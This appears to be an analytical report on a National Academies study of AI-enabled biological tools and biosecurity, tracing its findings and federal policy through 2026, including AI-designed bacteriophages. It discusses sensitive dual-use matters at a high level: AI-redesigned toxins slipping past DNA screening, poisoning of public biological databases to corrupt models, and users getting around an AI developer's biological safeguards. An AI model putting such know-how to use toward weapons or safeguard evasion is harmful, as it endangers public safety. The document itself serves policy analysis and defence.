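Biden had issued the memorandum to carry out section 4.8 of the AI order. Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the memorandum, which is not among the 78 actions on Trump's list. Instead, Trump gave the national security adviser 45 days, until 6 March 2025, to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term and recommend which to rescind. The National Academies published their table eight days after that deadline, when the memorandum's future was in doubt.

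The outcome of the review is unclear. On 5 June 2026 Trump issued his own memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, directing the security agencies to adopt the most advanced models and work with industry to protect them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the new memorandum but does not mention Biden's, so it does not show whether NSPM-11 replaced it.

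In June 2025, after the report came out, the Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept biosecurity among the risks it was to test for. Both addressees of the recommendation therefore still existed. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the classified tests that decide which models qualify will measure their cyber capabilities.

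## March 2025 to December 2026: what the report answered and how it has held up

The committee based its answers on the difference between designing a biological agent and making one. Synthetic biologists work in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the result. The National Academies concluded that AI-enabled biological tools add most at the design stage. They use the term "capability uplift", or ∆AI, for what AI adds to existing methods.

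### Item A: the risks

The committee assessed three harmful uses of the tools and judged designing toxins the easiest. Available tools could already do this, and could also redesign a known toxin so that a DNA supplier's screening software might miss it. Because toxins do not spread, the committee expected the harm to stay local.

Making an existing pathogen more virulent was harder. The tools might predict very specific features linked to virulence, but their training data were sparse and often contained errors, and virulence usually depends on many interactions between a pathogen and its host. Researchers could also predict some of these features without AI, so AI adds less.

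No available tool could design a virus from scratch, the capability that the committee thought would add most to the risk of an epidemic or pandemic. The committee also knew of no dataset suitable for training such a tool. The National Academies illustrated the shortage of data with the virus that causes COVID-19. Scientists had deposited more than 15 million of its sequences in one repository, but had measured traits such as immune evasion for only a small fraction of them. A model needs both the sequences and the measured traits to learn which changes matter. The committee added that viral evolution might be too chaotic to predict even with the best AI.

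Physical production remained a barrier in all three cases, though the committee thought automated laboratories might lower it in future.

These findings are expert judgements about the state of the science. The committee acknowledged a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of biological tools, because most published risk studies had tested chatbots, which the committee had excluded.

### The if-then strategy

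Since new AI capabilities depend on data, the committee proposed watching for the datasets that would make them possible. For example, if a large collection of viral sequences linked to records of how outbreaks spread becomes available, the government should check whether anyone is developing AI models of transmissibility that could help design new threats. Officials could test such a model in a closed computing environment. If its abilities passed a set threshold, they would carry out a full risk assessment using the 2018 framework.

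This approach is appealing because nobody has to predict the future or restrict research over a danger that may never arise. But the committee left the thresholds to the agencies, and the National Academies noted that no method exists for calculating how much data a model needs. Private companies also have no duty to deposit their data in national repositories, so officials could miss a dataset they were supposed to watch for.

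### Item B: the government's data

The committee mainly urged the government to build more public biological datasets, maintain them better and record where the data came from. It argued against broad restrictions. According to the National Academies, nobody can reliably identify in advance the data points that would let a model make dangerous predictions but not useful ones. The main alternative is to withhold large amounts of data, which the committee thought impractical and "more likely to hinder research".

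The chapter on data discusses access controls. The National Institutes of Health requires researchers to apply for access to human genetic data. Its All of Us programme goes further and keeps data in a closed online workspace, from which researchers cannot remove the models they train. The committee doubted that this approach would suit biological training data in general, but saw it as proof that an agency can contain everything from the data to the finished tool if necessary. Existing controls mainly protect privacy, and the committee did not recommend extending them to pathogen data.

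Its most detailed discussion of security is about sabotage. An attacker might, for example, plant false results in a public database so that a model trained on it proposes useless drugs and wastes time during a pandemic. Good records of who produced each dataset, and with what software, would help researchers find and reject corrupted data.

This only partly answers the order's question about national security. The committee gave a reasoned case against broad limits, but it did not identify which existing federal datasets are most sensitive or who should have access to them. Its lack of classified information may partly explain these omissions. Openness and control can also be combined to some extent. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* proposed that the Department of Energy create a central resource that would make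 data easier to use and also "protect and control access" to them.

### Item C: the benefits

AI can help with biosurveillance, the search for early signs of an outbreak. HealthMap, a system that scans reports from around the world, picked up early COVID-19 cases in China as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. The committee thought continuous AI monitoring of genetic data was within reach.

The National Academies expected AI to bring a larger change in medical countermeasures such as vaccines and antibodies. In early 2020, researchers needed six weeks after the release of the coronavirus's genetic sequence to publish the structure of its spike protein. The National Academies estimated that AI could now predict a similar structure in hours. An antibody is also a single protein, so it is much easier to turn from a design into a product than a virus is. The estimated time savings apply only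 to design, and a developer would still have to test and manufacture the product.

The committee found that many researchers lacked the data, hardware and training to use AI in biology. It looked to the National AI Research Resource pilot, a shared service that the National Science Foundation runs with 12 other federal agencies and 26 outside organisations, to help fill these gaps. For emergencies, it proposed a public–private partnership modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development, and on a consortium that gave pandemic researchers time on supercomputers. The partnership would provide AI tools and computing power at all times and expand quickly in a crisis. The recommendation includes no budget or timetable.

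### The seven recommendations

| Number | Addressed to | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | Departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Energy and Homeland Security, and other research agencies | Keep funding research on infectious agents and build biosurveillance networks |
| 1-2 | Health and Human Services and Defense, including their research agencies | Fund AI design tools for countermeasures |
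| 1-3 | Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, Energy, Defense | Set up the public–private partnership |
| 2 | Defense and the US AI Safety Institute | Develop the if-then strategy |
| 3-1 | National Institutes of Health, National Science Foundation, Energy, the advanced research agencies for health and defence, and other funders | Create public training data and advanced biological models |
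| 3-2 | Federal agencies that hold or fund biological databases | Treat the databases as strategic assets and track the origin of data |
| 3-3 | The National AI Research Resource pilot | Explore central repositories for training data |

Six of the report's seven recommendations are for agencies to fund, build or maintain something. Only Recommendation 2 deals directly with the misuse of AI models, and none is addressed to AI companies or DNA suppliers. The committee concluded that DNA screening methods need more research, but made no recommendation about them.

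Recommendations 2 and 3-1 are also in tension. The committee wanted the government to pay for better training data, but it treated the appearance of such data as a warning sign. The recommendations are compatible if the same agencies carry out both, but the committee did not propose assessing a dataset before its release.

### AI-generated viruses

The most direct test of the report's findings came from Brian Hie, who had written its background paper. In September 2025, he and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026.

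The team used AI models trained on DNA to generate thousands of complete phage genomes, with a well-studied natural phage as a template. According to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), the team made and tested 285 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Each had 67 to 392 new mutations compared with its closest natural relative. King and colleagues also found that a mixture of the new phages overcame bacteria resistant to the template phage. Such mixtures could help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

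The committee's statement that no tool could design a virus from scratch now looks too broad. Its defenders could reply that the phage team had a natural template, and that the committee used "de novo" to mean design without an existing example. The formal conclusion in the National Academies' chapter on risks covered only transmissible agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential", and the phage study does not contradict it. The template phage's genome, at 5,386 letters of DNA, is shorter than those of most viruses that infect people, and the team did not have to predict how a disease would develop or spread in humans. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* also says the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

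The result matters more for the if-then strategy. The committee had said the government should assess the risk of bioweapons if models could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus." The phages were new and could replicate, but it is unclear whether the models produced them predictably. Fewer than 6% of the tested designs worked. Simon Jackson, a phage researcher at Waikato University, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the working phages had picked up mutations, so natural evolution may have helped. The committee never said what success rate would count, but that was its own omission and an assessment restricts nobody, so the case for one was still strong. The Congressional Research Service mentions no such assessment in its November 2026 brief on AI and biosecurity.

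The strategy also depends on officials having time to act between the warning and the danger. An expert interviewed by Scientific American did not know whether early signs of viral design ability would lead to full ability in six months or a year.

The study is also relevant to item B. The team had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, and the Arc Institute says that the models therefore cannot generate human viral sequences. The models were still useful for work on phages, although they are presumably less useful for designing human vaccines. How much a restriction reduces a model's usefulness therefore depends on the model's purpose. The committee did not account for this in its general argument against restrictions.

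In a commentary in Science, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called the precaution "commendable" but warned that others could partly undo it with further training. According to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, they considered it an open question how easy this would be. They wanted new oversight from bodies such as the National Institutes of Health and the World Health Organization. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, was less worried. He told the Science Media Centre that the risk was lower than with ordinary language models, because researchers have to test each genome in a laboratory and few of the genomes work.

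### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

The finding on toxins has held up better. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had spoken to the committee in August 2024, and his colleagues studied the risk that AI-redesigned genes could get past DNA suppliers' screening software. They alerted experts and helped develop patches before publishing. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that even after the patches, four common screening tools missed an average of 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences, though not all of these would necessarily have produced a working toxin. This supports the committee's view that screening is useful but imperfect.

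### Chatbots

Developers and officials have given chatbots more attention than the committee did. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework for assessing and reducing biological and other risks. It has since offered up to $50,000 to people who find a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June Anthropic proposed that governments require leading developers to test their models for four categories of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons.

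Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had got around its biological safeguards, including those meant to keep out people in certain regions. The users were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm. The episode shows that determined users can evade the controls, but not how much the models would help someone make a weapon.

The committee had anticipated this measurement problem. It excluded chatbots from its main assessment, but the report's chapter on data discusses how to test them. Most tests measured how well a model answered science questions, and evaluators assumed that one that answered poorly would be of little use to an attacker. A more direct method is to give the same task to two groups, only one of which can use the model, and compare the results. The committee considered the whole field of chatbot testing immature.

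Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center see the most immediate danger in chatbots and open biological tools that help inexperienced people find information and solve practical problems. They regard AI-assisted pathogen design as the gravest long-term danger. The committee studied pathogen design much more closely than the help AI gives inexperienced people. It did consider whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might one day reduce the practical know-how an attacker needs.

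### Reception

Alexander Titus, a committee member, defended the findings a week after the release. He wrote on The Connected Ideas Project that people often overstate the risks of AI in biology, and called the idea of a pandemic-ready pathogen at the push of a button "pure science fiction". He argued that AI helps defenders as well as attackers, and that even the best drug-discovery systems need teams of experts to interpret and test their results.

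Titus's point about laboratory work still stands, since the phage team had to make and test hundreds of genomes. But he also wrote that designing a functional, novel virus "remains far beyond AI's current capabilities", and six months later Hie and colleagues had used AI to design functional, novel phages.

*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praised the strategy for relying on what officials can observe. Its author describes Titus as a friend and colleague, so the praise is not wholly independent. The post cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model of the kind the committee had left out, to show that AI could not yet create self-replicating pathogens. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a later post in the same series, calls the shortage of data reassuring because it keeps some dangerous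 abilities out of reach.

No published criticism of the report itself has come to light. Inglesby and Hanke's call for oversight comes closest, since it implies that monitoring and voluntary precautions are not enough. The committee's reasoning suggests a reply: controls can also obstruct the people they are meant to protect. According to the National Academies, mpox vaccine researchers were locked out of AlphaFold 3 for several weeks because its developers had tried to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to design controls carefully, but a delay of a few weeks in one project is weak evidence against having any.

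### Uptake in federal policy

There is no established link between the report and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The administration warned in the plan that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens, as quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. By then, the National Academies and many others had examined the same danger.

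In July 2026 the White House released a policy on stopping high-risk life sciences research. The Congressional Research Service traces it to Trump's Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, and does not connect it with the report. The policy covers plans to create or modify a dangerous agent first designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as a hostile country, is involved. Hanke pointed out this gap in The New York Times (2026) a week after the policy came out.

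The policy fits the committee's view that the danger becomes real only when someone makes the agent, but the Congressional Research Service's summary describes nothing like the if-then strategy. The same is true of the November 2026 policy on DNA screening, which covers benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. The committee had identified these machines as a way around commercial screening, but the overlap is not evidence that the committee influenced the policy, because the government's 2024 framework already covered them.

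The Congressional Research Service's brief does not mention the report or propose its if-then strategy. The closest match to the committee's recommendations is a Senate bill, S. 4069, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for making biological datasets ready for AI. The brief does not say where the idea for the bill came from.
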